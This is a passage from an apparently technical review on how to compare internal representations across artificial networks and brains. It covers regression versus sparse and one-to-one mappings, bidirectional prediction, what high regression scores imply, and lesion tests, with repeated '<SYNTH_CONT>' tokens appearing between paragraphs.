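This mapping predicted the same layer considerably better than ridge regression did. The seven-layer network, trained on a million photographs, did not do substantially better than this mapping. The Zippering Transform also had higher specificity than ridge regression, soft matching and the seven-layer network. It has no more weights to fit than a linear mapping between the same units, so the improvement came from building in the right nonlinear function rather than from extra freedom to blend units.

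The exact version needs a nonlinear function that can be undone, which rules out ReLU. With artificial networks, it is easier to record the sums directly and fit an ordinary linear regression to them. Neuroscientists usually can't do this because they record how often neurons fire, not the input that makes them fire. For brains, Thobani and colleagues used an approximate version that reshapes the source responses to look more like a bell curve and replaces the softplus with an exponential. Among the artificial networks, the approximate version beat ridge regression but did not match the exact one.

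### The same tests in mice and people

The mouse data were recordings from neurons in six brain areas, taken from 31 mice as they viewed 118 images or other visual stimuli. Thobani and colleagues predicted each mouse's neural responses from the pooled responses of the others. Soft matching was again the least accurate, ridge regression was much more accurate, and the approximate Zippering Transform was the most accurate. Soft matching also had lower specificity than the other two.

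For people, they mapped seven visual areas from one person to another using scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Prince and colleagues also used. Ridge regression did best on both accuracy and specificity. Its scores also followed the order of the areas in the visual hierarchy more closely than soft matching's did. The Zippering Transform predicted nearly as well but showed no advantage, possibly because voxels average over too many neurons for the nonlinear function to be detectable.

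This part of the study also tested lasso, with and without the positivity constraint. Both versions had lower accuracy and specificity than ridge regression. This result is the most direct evidence against the sparse, positive mappings that Prince and colleagues recommend.

But the source here was a human brain scan, and scans are noisy. Suppose several source voxels carry the same signal as the target, each with its own independent noise as strong as the signal. If the mapping averages $k$ of these voxels, the best R² it can reach for the signal is

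$$R^2=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

A dense mapping gains accuracy by averaging out noise, even when each voxel would be a good counterpart on its own. A mapping from one voxel scores 0.5, and a mapping from ten scores 0.91. Lasso tends to keep only some of these voxels. Prince and colleagues used a noiseless network as the source, so averaging could help much less.

The case for sparse mappings also rests on the assumption that individual units matter. This assumption is more plausible for a neuron or a unit in a network than for a voxel, whose boundaries depend on the scanner. The human result is therefore better evidence about how to compare brain scans than about whether lasso can find corresponding units in two artificial networks.

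### Predicting in both directions

Studies that compare networks with brains usually predict the brain's responses from the network's. Thobani and colleagues argue that studies should also predict the network's responses from the brain's. When mice are compared with each other, any mouse can be the source or the target of the prediction, so a network that resembles a typical mouse should relate to the mice in both directions as they relate to each other.

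The direction of prediction affects the argument for strict mappings. When Thobani and colleagues predicted mouse brains from four candidate networks, soft matching separated the networks more clearly than ridge regression did. When they predicted the networks from the brains, ridge regression separated them more clearly. Averaged over both directions, the two methods performed about equally well.

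Earlier work had compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, which are trained to place units with similar responses near each other. Linear regression from network to brain did not distinguish the two kinds, while one-to-one matching favoured a topographic network. In the human data, Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression from brain to network also favoured the topographic networks, and separated the candidates much more strongly than soft matching did. Dense mappings may therefore appear weak partly because they have been used in only one direction.

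*Reverse Predictivity* (2025) supports this with recordings from macaques. The study used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other stylised versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about half of the variance in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex often contained many units that could not be predicted from the cortex. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's gave similar scores in both directions, so the limited number of recorded neurons probably doesn't explain the whole asymmetry. The units that could be predicted from the cortex were also better at predicting human behaviour.

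A good score in the reverse direction has its own problem, though. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed how a vision network trained so that more of its variance fell along a few directions. The share of the network's variance that macaque neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%. To combine the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ they used

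$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

which stays low if either score is low. This combined score rose from about 20% to 31%.

If the reported averages combine according to that formula, the forward score fell from roughly 60% to roughly 33%. Kostousov and colleagues call this loss modest, but it looks substantial. The network's activations also came to vary along fewer effective dimensions, which alone may have made them easier to predict. A rise in the reverse score therefore does not by itself show that a network has become more like a brain.

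The reverse direction is easier to interpret between two artificial networks, where noise and unrecorded units are not a problem.

### Telling families of networks apart

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested similarity measures on 35 vision networks trained on the same photographs. They divided the networks into six families by architecture and by whether they had learned from labels. They counted a measure as good if it gave higher similarity to two networks from the same family than to two from different families.

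They quantified this with d′, which divides the gap between the average scores by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores within or between families. They also calculated silhouettes and the probability that a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families. This probability is 0.5 for a measure that can't tell families apart.

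| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes (rotation) | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Unrestricted linear | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no mapping. It measures how differently a network responds to each pair of images, then checks whether the other network also responds differently to the same pairs. Among the measures that do fit a mapping, the strictest separated the families best. An expanded version of the study by Wu and colleagues reported nearly the same numbers and the same order. It also reported that combining several measures separated the families far better than any single measure, with a d′ of 12.42.

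Soft matching thus beat linear regression here on the silhouette score, the same measure of specificity on which it lost to ridge regression in Thobani and colleagues' tests. The choice of statistic therefore can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues fitted their linear mappings by ordinary least squares, without a ridge penalty, but that probably doesn't explain it either. With 50,000 photographs and layers of at most a few thousand units, a penalty should hardly have changed the result.

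The two studies use different criteria. Thobani and colleagues wanted a mapping to rate a layer as similar across networks that differ only in their seed, and as different from the network's other layers. Wu and colleagues compared only one layer per network, close to the output, and wanted the mapping to rate these layers as different when the networks had different designs. Networks from different families may have learned much of the same information by that layer. If so, a linear mapping correctly rates them as similar, and its low d′ reflects a real similarity between the networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that expecting families to separate reflects human intuition, and that networks from different families may converge.

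Neither version of the study tested lasso, so the results support strict mappings in general more than sparse regression in particular.

The expanded version contradicts Thobani and colleagues on how well each measure separates brain areas across people. It also used the human scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, but soft matching did better than linear regression, both at separating the areas and at recovering their order in the visual hierarchy. Thobani and colleagues found the reverse on both counts.

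This time the penalty could plausibly explain the disagreement. With only 1,000 images and far more voxels, ordinary least squares would overfit the scans more than the ridge regression that Thobani and colleagues used. The studies also divided the visual areas differently and used different scores. Running both methods on the same areas would show how much of the disagreement comes from the penalty.

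### Matching the layers of language models

A mapping can also predict very well without showing which layer corresponds to which. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) compared two sizes each of the language models Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They ran 2,552 short texts through each model and averaged the activations over each text's tokens. For every layer in one model, they looked for the layer in another that predicted it best.

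Linear mappings predicted activations on held-out texts with average correlations of 0.69 to 0.85, depending on the pair of models. But the best-matching layers followed no orderly pattern. If the two models processed text in similar stages, we would expect early layers to match early layers and late layers to match late ones.

Shah and Khosla's own method did find such an order. It uses soft matching first for units and then for layers, so each layer in one model must divide its weight among the layers of the other, and no single layer can be the match for every layer in the other model. They gave each pair of models a score for this order, which reaches 1 when all the matches lie at the same relative depth, and their method scored between 0.83 and 0.96. However, its predictions were much less accurate, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.56.

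The improvement came largely from matching all the layers together, rather than from the strict mapping itself. Ordinary soft matching, which is also strict but compares single layers, often failed to put the layers in order. For four of the six pairs of models, it scored between 0.59 and 0.67, no better than the score of about 0.67 that would come from spreading the matches evenly over all the layers. Shah and Khosla did not try matching all the layers together with linear mappings, which might also have put the layers in order.

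Corresponding layers may also be hard to identify in language models. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a late layer still carries much of the information from earlier ones. Many source layers may then predict a target layer almost equally well, so small errors could determine which one ranks first. Consistent with this, when Shah and Khosla shuffled which layers their method had matched, the correlation for the two largest models fell only from 0.383 to 0.374.

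The small number of texts may also have made the choice of layer less reliable. About 2,040 were available for fitting, while these models' layers have between 896 and 3,072 units.

Shah and Khosla found similarly disordered matches in human brain scans, where linear mappings failed to pair each visual area with the same area in another person. This is hard to reconcile with the high specificity that Thobani and colleagues report for ridge regression on the same dataset. However, picking the single best area is a stricter test than comparing average scores, because one unusually informative area can score highest every time.

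### Finding the layer and finding the unit

Differences in the size of the parts explain much of the disagreement. Prince and colleagues tested whether a mapping could tell apart two groups of units from the same layer, whereas Thobani and colleagues tested whether it could tell apart whole layers or brain areas. A whole layer contains both face units and scene units, so ridge regression can mix them up, predicting another network's face units partly from scene units, and still identify the right layer.

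The opposite can happen with a strict mapping. In the GPT-2 copies that Gurnee and colleagues compared, only 1–5% of neurons had close partners. A method that pairs single units will find those few and give most of the layer a low score, even if the two layers carry much the same information. The score would be accurate for individual neurons, but it would make the layers harder to recognise as counterparts.

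Researchers still disagree about whether sparse regression helps find corresponding units in two artificial networks. Prince and colleagues' evidence comes from predicting brain activity, and it favours positivity much more than sparsity. The result against lasso comes from predicting one brain's activity from another's. Li and colleagues fitted lasso mappings between artificial networks, but they measured prediction error and did not check whether the mappings found the right units.

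A more direct test would use two copies of a network trained from different seeds. The researcher would identify the face units in both, remove them from the source, and try to predict the target's face units from the remaining source units. A mapping suited to finding counterparts should do badly at this. If ridge regression still does well and positive lasso does not, that would support Prince and colleagues' recommendation, without the complications of noise and voxels.

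Sparsity may also be more useful outside the regression weights. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) compared an AlexNet with three pathways in the human visual system. The ventral pathway is mainly involved in recognising objects, the lateral one in perceiving movement and social interaction, and the dorsal one in guiding action. Ridge regression predicted all three similarly well, scoring 0.18 for the ventral and lateral pathways and 0.23 for the dorsal one. This is surprising because the network was trained only to recognise objects.

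Marvi and colleagues then split each system's responses into 20 sparse, non-negative components, such as one for faces and one for food. For every pair of images, they checked how often both images activated the same component most strongly, and compared the network with the brain on this measure. The score was 0.19 for the ventral pathway, 0.05 for the lateral and 0.06 for the dorsal. When they instead paired the components one to one, the similarity was modest for all three pathways, so strict matching again hid the difference between them.

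Thobani and colleagues suggest a compromise between dense and one-to-one mappings. It would account for the nonlinear function, as the Zippering Transform does, but allow linear blending only within small groups of units that recur across networks or brains. They expect this to come closer to the strictest mapping that still works, but have not built it yet because it would require finding the groups from the data. Such a mapping could match parts like Li and colleagues' clusters of four units, which spanned similar spaces in two networks but divided them up differently.

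## Does a high regression score show that two networks work the same way?

Suppose a regression from a layer of network A predicts the units in a layer of network B with an R² of 0.9 on new inputs. This score shows that A's layer carries most of the signals in B's layer. It is strong evidence that the two networks compute in the same way only if networks that work differently rarely predict each other this well. Researchers can check how often that happens by testing networks whose workings they know or have deliberately altered.

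### Same output, different hidden layers

Blending the hidden units of a two-layer linear network with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ needn't change its output. An unpenalised regression can undo such a blend, so the blend alone wouldn't lower R². But Braun and colleagues show that the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights ignore them or cancel them out.

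They divide solutions into two kinds by what determines the hidden layer's geometry, meaning how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs. In a task-specific solution, the training data determine this geometry completely. One example is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is unique up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. In a task-agnostic solution, the geometry depends on which of the many possible sets of weights the network has. For example, they found weights for which the hidden activations for 16 items form the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy of animals, plants and objects.

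Suppose, for example, that the inputs vary in colour, $c$, and size, $s$, which are independent and have variance 1. One task is to output the colour, and another is to output the size. A task-specific network represents only the variable it outputs, whereas a task-agnostic one may represent both.

| Source | Target | Same task? | Pooled R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network carrying $c$ and $s$ | Colour network carrying $c$ | Yes | 1 |
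| Colour network carrying $c$ | Colour network carrying $c$ and $s$ | Yes | 1/2 |
| Size network carrying $c$ and $s$ | Colour network carrying $c$ | No | 1 |
| Size network carrying $s$ | Colour network carrying $c$ | No | 0 |

The second pair gets a mediocre score even though its two networks compute the same function, while the third gets a perfect score with networks that compute different functions. More data wouldn't change either result.

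Braun and colleagues found much the same pattern when they let networks drift at random among solutions with minimal error and fitted ridge regressions between their hidden layers. Pairs computing the same function had slightly higher R² on average, but the type of solution mattered more. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks well even when the two computed different functions. Among pairs computing the same function, R² was lowest when a task-specific network was used to predict a task-agnostic one.

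These simulations used only 16 hidden units and four training inputs, and the researchers describe scoring the fit itself, with no mention of held-out inputs. Overfitting could therefore explain some of the high scores, but not the pattern in the table, which would hold on any number of new inputs. A linear network whose hidden layer preserves the whole input can perfectly predict the hidden layer of every other linear network, and so can an untrained linear network with enough hidden units.

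In the reverse case, we keep a network's $W_1$ and replace $W_2$. The hidden layer stays the same, so regression gives an R² of 1 in both directions, but the output can be completely different.

### Idle and duplicated units

A ReLU network can't absorb an arbitrary rotation of its hidden layer, but there are other ways to change its units without changing its output. Braun and colleagues used two that work for any input:

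- They added idle units, which have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy.

Idle units can change a regression score a lot. Suppose a source predicts each of a target's 100 units with an R² of 0.9. If we add 100 idle units to the target, and the source predicts each with an R² of 0.3, the mean R² falls to 0.6. If we add the idle units to the source instead, they give the regression more signals to use and can raise the score. Duplicate units carry no new signal, but in the target they make the same signal count twice in the mean, and in the source they weaken the ridge penalty on the signal they share.

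The researchers also made a less exact but more dramatic change to a network with 1,024 hidden units they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce elephants, so the question is what keeps trained networks away from such solutions. Good performance on new data isn't enough. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues prove that neither the lowest possible error on a second dataset nor robustness to noise in the inputs rules out task-agnostic solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does. If we add small random errors to both layers, scaled suitably, the expected loss over $n$ inputs is

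$$\frac{1}{2n}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert W_1x_k\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+c\Big)$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on the noise or on the choice of solution. The first term is there because errors in the output weights do more damage when hidden activations are large, and the second because large output weights amplify errors in the hidden layer. In the colour task, a network that also carries size has to give it an outgoing weight of exactly zero. Any error in that weight lets size leak into the answer. Only task-specific solutions minimise this loss.

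The digit networks behaved similarly. As noise in the weights increased, test error rose faster in networks with idle units than in the originals. It also rose faster in networks with duplicated units, though less so, because the errors in the two copies partly averaged out. If training or evolution favors robustness to noise, separate networks may come to resemble each other as a result. Braun and colleagues think researchers have to demonstrate this bias in each case rather than assume it.

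### Training a network to be hard to predict

Another way to test the inference is to look for a network that solves the task but doesn't match the usual solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step. Their networks had 128 units and learned three tasks from neuroscience. In the first, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and must add up whichever stream a cue selects. In the second, it must remember the latest signal in each of three channels, and in the third, an angle it saw earlier.

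They first trained 40 ordinary networks per task, using ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. These networks predicted each other almost perfectly. They then trained a new network with a penalty for activity linearly related to that of one ordinary network, the reference.

The direction of the regression was crucial. If the penalty had applied to predicting the new network from the reference, the new network could have lowered the score by keeping a full copy of the usual solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity. Suppose the copied activity has a total variance of 3 and the irrelevant activity has a total variance of 297. The reference can predict only the copied part, so the pooled R² is about 3/300, or 0.01, even though the new network still solves the task in the usual way. As with the three-signal layer described earlier, signals missing from the source lower the score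 in only one direction.

Qian and Pehlevan work out the limit. If the reference's activity lies in $k$ dimensions and the regression uses $n$ data points, then as the irrelevant activity grows,

$$R^2(\text{reference}\to\text{new})\approx\frac{k}{n}\qquad\qquad R^2(\text{new}\to\text{reference})=1$$

The remaining $k/n$ is roughly the chance-level fit described earlier. The same manipulation can also bring representational similarity analysis and CKA scores close to zero, even for a network that contains a perfect copy.

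They therefore penalised the new network for how well its activity predicted the reference's. The penalty applies even to a hidden copy of the reference, because the regression would pick out the copy and give no weight to everything else. They also left out the part of the activity that directly drives the output, since any network that solves the task must be able to reproduce it.

For the resulting networks, a low score in the right direction did come with a different mechanism. Ordinary networks stored information in activity patterns that stay fixed once the network reaches them. The new ones mostly used oscillations, so the pattern that encoded a remembered angle kept rotating. By a separate measure, which compares how activity evolves over time, they were also far from all the ordinary networks.

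Ordinary networks, however, usually did better than the alternatives under the conditions used in training, and one alternative for the angle task had learned the task less well. Other alternatives did better than ordinary networks in difficult conditions, such as when the inputs were very noisy. So more than one mechanism can solve the tasks, but these results don't show that the mechanisms produce identical behaviour.

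In the angle task, the new networks could still predict some of the ordinary networks' activity, but not after the researchers removed the activity that drives the output. Any two networks that give the same answers will share some of this output-driving activity, so a modest positive score doesn't show that they reach those answers in the same way.

### Picking the right network from a line-up

These experiments show that regression can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. Han and colleagues studied this as a problem of choosing between models of the brain. Networks with very different designs predicted recordings from the macaque visual cortex about equally well. In three of the four areas they examined, the standard deviation of the models' scores was below 0.03. Either the networks were equally good models, or regression couldn't distinguish them.

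To find out, they ran the test mentioned earlier with a known network in place of the brain. The candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across image patches and across features. The correct source had the same architecture as the target but a different seed, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an identical copy. These conditions were better than a neuroscientist could expect with a real brain, because there was no noise and the correct source was always among the candidates.

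The highest regression score identified the correct network for most target layers, but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best predictor was CORnet-S, which has them. Anyone who relied on the ranking would have wrongly inferred that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

They also tested whether the scores could distinguish a convolutional target from a transformer when none of the sources had the target's exact architecture. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, and for most target layers the average scores of the two groups differed significantly. The exceptions were three of VGG13's 12 layers, six of ResNet34's 18 and one of ViT-L/16's 24. But individual scores overlapped in almost every layer, so a researcher with only a few candidates could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. They also noticed that AlexNet predicted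 the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The brain presumably has a different architecture from AlexNet, so a score that high can't be good evidence of a shared architecture.

A defender of regression could reply that two networks with different wiring may learn the same computation, in which case similar scores would be correct. This is plausible for ResNet18 and CORnet-S, because some researchers regard recurrent networks as ResNets that reuse the same weights at every layer, although this ResNet18 does not reuse weights. The reply supports using regression to compare what networks compute, but not how they are built.

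Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a larger line-up with 20 vision models and realistic noise. Their study concerns human judgments rather than the activations of neurons or units. In the original data, people looked at three photographs and picked the odd one out, in about 4.5 million trials. To predict these choices, the researchers applied a fitted linear transformation to a late layer of each model and found the two photographs that were most similar in the transformed space. The remaining photograph was the predicted odd one out.

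Several models predicted people's choices nearly as well as human variability allows, with no clear winner. The researchers then let each fitted model play the part of the human:

1. They sampled artificial choices from one model, with about as much randomness as people show.
2. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the one that had produced them.
3. They checked which model best predicted choices about photographs not used in the fitting.

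The model that had produced the data won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand trials, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million. Guessing would give 5%. Reducing every model to 500 features didn't help, so differences in the number of weights weren't the main problem. The mistakes were also systematic, with a version of OpenAI's CLIP often winning when another model had produced the data.

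Fitting probably made the models more alike. Models whose geometry had to change most to match human judgments were the hardest to recover. With less flexible transformations, the models predicted human judgments less accurately but were easier to tell apart. Avitan and Golan caution that this trade-off may differ in size for neural data, where each response is a set of continuous measurements instead of one choice out of three. Comparisons between two artificial networks have no noise, and Han and colleagues' mostly correct choices suggest that the problem is smaller there.

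Weak controls can produce false positives too. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) made 414 comparisons between language-model features and brain recordings. In 196 of them, the features improved predictions over a simple baseline. None passed when the features also had to beat the best of several tougher controls, including random features and the model's own features shifted in time.

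### Does training avoid the odd solutions?

The elephants and the oscillating networks all took special effort to produce. If ordinary training reaches only a small part of the set of possible solutions, networks that work differently but predict each other well may be rare in practice. Some theory now supports this.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study a ReLU network learning a very simple target, such as the input's first coordinate, $x_1$. Two units are enough:

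$$x_1=\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,-x_1)$$

With four units, there are infinitely many other ways to do it. Let $u$ and $v$ be directions 60 degrees to either side of $x_1$. Then

$$x_1=\max(0,u\cdot x)-\max(0,-u\cdot x)+\max(0,v\cdot x)-\max(0,-v\cdot x)$$

Both formulas are exact for every input, but in the second, no unit points along $x_1$. The units of networks using these two formulas couldn't predict each other perfectly, because their ReLUs switch on at different inputs.

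Both versions have zero error, so the loss doesn't favor either one, and training would stay at whichever one it started from. But the researchers prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, brings every unit close to the target direction or its opposite if the initial weights are small enough. At the start, the network's output is almost zero, so the error is almost the same as the target. This error pushes every unit along the target direction, wherever the unit points, and the units line up before they grow large enough to fit the target. The initial weights still affect how large each unit becomes, but correlation ignores scale.

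For deep linear networks, Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, reach an even stronger conclusion. They treat SGD with step size $\eta$ as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The second term favours solutions with small gradients. Almost all solutions that minimise the ordinary loss have different hidden geometries, but those that also minimise the second term have the same one, apart from rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth, or receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports the predicted agreement in two linear networks trained separately on transformed images of digits.

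Every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other. A regression would give an R² of 1 for any pair of layers, so the score would not show which layers do corresponding work. Ziyin and Chuang explain that the intermediate layers of these networks hardly compute anything.

The proof also covers only the minima of the modified loss and doesn't show that training reaches them. The perfect match can fail if the networks receive different features of the data, or if training uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that smallest-weight solutions are task-specific. Smallest-weight networks trained on the same data share a geometry at a given layer, but with weight decay that geometry depends on how the inputs were transformed, so the match fails when the two networks receive differently transformed inputs.

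None of this theory covers large nonlinear networks. Tsikouras and colleagues leave more complex targets and larger initial weights as open problems. The 40 ordinary recurrent networks trained on each task are better evidence that training narrows the range of solutions in practice, though the networks were small and the tasks simple. Large networks such as GPT-2 contain near-duplicate neurons, so training doesn't remove all the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe.

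### How much a score can support

A high score on new inputs shows that a linear readout of the source layer can recover the target layer's signals, at least for inputs like those tested. To conclude that the networks work the same way, we also need reason to think that networks working differently would have scored lower. That is reasonable for two networks with the same architecture, training method and data, if untrained networks and networks trained on other tasks score much worse. High scores at adjacent layers also help, because under Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, exact agreement at both layers forces the used units to match. The argument is weakest when someone has optimised the score itself. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data to score as highly as possible against neural recordings, and found that a high score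 doesn't guarantee that the data encode task-relevant information in the same way as the recordings.

A low score means that the mapping failed to recover some of the target's signals from the source. Those signals may be missing from the source, or present in a form that a linear mapping can't recover. They may also belong to idle units, which don't affect the target's output. In an artificial network, the researcher can identify idle units from their outgoing weights and score the target again without them.

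Running the regression in both directions narrows the possibilities:

| A predicts B | B predicts A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Well | The layers carry much the same signals, but later layers may use them differently |
| Well | Badly | A carries B's signals and others, which may or may not affect A's output |
| Badly | Badly | Each layer carries signals that the mapping can't find in the other, but the outputs may still agree |

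How much evidence a score provides also depends on the mapping. Suppose that 90% of network pairs that work alike score above some threshold, but so do 60% of pairs that work differently. A score above the threshold multiplies the odds that a pair works alike by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A score below it multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so a low score is more informative here. Flexible mappings tend to produce this situation, as when scene units predicted the brain's face area as well as face units did. If, under a stricter mapping, 70% of the pairs that work alike and only 10% of the others scored above the threshold, a high score would multiply the odds by 7.

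## Do the units that predict each other do the same job when silenced?

A regression can match a unit that responds to wheels in one network with a similar unit in another, even if only the first network uses wheels to recognise cars. If both units were silenced, the first network would start to miss cars, while the second would recognise them as well as before. Researchers call this silencing a lesion, by analogy with brain injury, and usually do it by setting only the chosen units' activations to zero.

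### Lesioning both networks

The full test needs a source network A and a target network B with the same kind of output, such as a choice among the same 1,000 classes.

1. Choose a group of units in B, for example the 40 that respond most selectively to wheels. Fit a mapping that predicts them from a layer of A, and check it on held-out images.
2. Rank A's units by their absolute weights in the mapping, added up over the 40 target units. Normalise the units before fitting, because otherwise a unit can get a large weight just because its activations are small.
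3. Silence the highest-ranked units in A, say the top 1%, and record how much accuracy drops for each class. This list of losses is the deficit profile.
4. Silence the 40 chosen units in B and record B's deficit profile.
5. Correlate the two profiles across the classes.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 5 with many random groups of A's units that match the top group in number and average activity.
7. Do all of this once with ridge regression and once with lasso.

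The table shows what the results might look like with only four classes. The numbers are invented, and each is a loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Silenced units | Bus | Bicycle | Car | Canoe | Correlation with B's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's wheel units | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 | – |
| A's top units under lasso | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A's top units under ridge | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.32 |
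| Random units in A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The lasso lesion gets a perfect correlation although it does only half as much damage as the lesion in B. Correlation ignores the size of the losses, so the size is worth reporting too. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports the drop in overall accuracy and the range of the drops for individual classes for each lesion, and compares both figures with those for random groups of units.

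Random groups are also needed because some classes are fragile. If a class's photographs are hard to tell from another's, almost any damage will make the network misclassify some of them, so even unrelated lesions can have similar profiles. Noise makes profiles look less similar than they are. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so each photograph counts for two percentage points of the class's accuracy, and small losses are hard to measure. One can estimate the effect of noise by measuring the same lesion's profile on two halves of the photographs and correlating the results.

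No published study appears to have used regression to match units between two artificial networks and then tested whether silencing the matched units has the same effect in both. Nandan and colleagues came closest. They silenced the neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2 and found that this did the most damage in the first layer. But they didn't use regression, and they measured the overall change in predictions, not whether matched neurons in two copies support the same predictions.

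Other studies transfer interventions between networks but don't silence units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) edits one part of a reference network's internal state and tests whether an equivalent edit has the same effect in ten independently trained networks. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) looks for a mapping between two networks' activations that preserves their behaviour.

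### Equal predictions, different deficits

Prince and colleagues ran part of the test in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, with a human brain area as the target. The source was the 4,096 units of fc6, the first fully connected layer of an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The target was a single number for each photograph, the average response of one part of the right fusiform face area (FFA) in one person from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

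They predicted this number with ordinary ridge regression and, separately, with lasso under a positivity constraint. They fitted each on 1,000 photographs with 25 penalties, scored every fit on 1,000 other photographs, and kept the penalty that scored best. The two mappings predicted about equally well. Both scores are probably slightly too high, because they used the same photographs to choose the penalty and to measure the final score.

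For each mapping, they then silenced only the 41 units with the largest absolute weights (1% of the layer) and measured the loss of accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The losses from the two lesions had a correlation of only 0.149 across classes, so one accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other. Several of the classes that lost the most accuracy from the lasso lesion, such as trombone and balance beam, have faces in their photographs. Those that lost the most from the ridge lesion included container ship and pole.

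Mappings with equal scores therefore matched different units to the face area. Taken literally, the ridge mapping implies that damage to this area should make container ships harder to recognise.

The lasso deficits look more plausible for an area that people need to recognise faces. But the evidence is a few examples from the top of a list of 1,000 classes, and there was no matching brain lesion to compare with either profile. Stroke patients might eventually provide such comparisons, at least for language. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) used 214 patients' errors in a naming test to predict where their brains were damaged. For some language areas, the predictions were moderately to highly accurate in patients left out of the fitting.

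The case study covers one brain area in one person, and the two mappings differ in both sparsity and positivity. In the group's earlier work on the FFA, positivity made the larger difference. Adding ridge regression with the positivity constraint and lasso without it would show whether sparsity or positivity changed the deficits here.

They also report no random lesions for the case study, so it is hard to say how low a correlation of 0.149 is, but a related experiment gives a rough idea. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) added a simple classifier to an AlexNet trained without labels. They then silenced all the units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, one category at a time. The face and scene profiles had a correlation of −0.21, and the average over all pairs of profiles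 was 0.02. So 0.149 is closer to what they found for units with different preferences than to the 1 expected from identical groups. The comparison is loose, though, because their lesions covered many layers and their accuracy measure was more lenient.

The same experiment shows how selective a lesion can be. Silencing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points for the ten classes it harmed most, which included several dog breeds as well as seat belts and cradles. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy for the same classes by 2.4 points. To avoid exaggerating the effect, the experiment used one set of photographs to find the ten classes and another to measure the losses. Silencing random groups with the same number of units in each layer did not produce meaningful differences between classes.

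### Large weights and large effects

A large weight in the mapping does not tell us what a unit does in its own network. Consider the last hidden layer of A, and let $v_{ic}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to the score of class $c$. Silencing a unit with activation $a_i$ changes that score by

$$\Delta_c=-a_i\,v_{ic}$$

The mapping's weight $w_{ij}$ does not appear in this formula. If $v_{ic}$ is close to zero for every class, silencing the unit has almost no effect, however well it predicts the target. In earlier layers, the effect also depends on the nonlinear functions between the unit and the output.

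A unit's activity can be a misleading guide to how much it contributes to a network's output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a 36-unit recurrent network to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They silenced the units in many combinations to measure how much each unit contributed to the output at each moment. One unit's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed a great deal because later steps amplified its signal. Units with very similar activity also made very different contributions.

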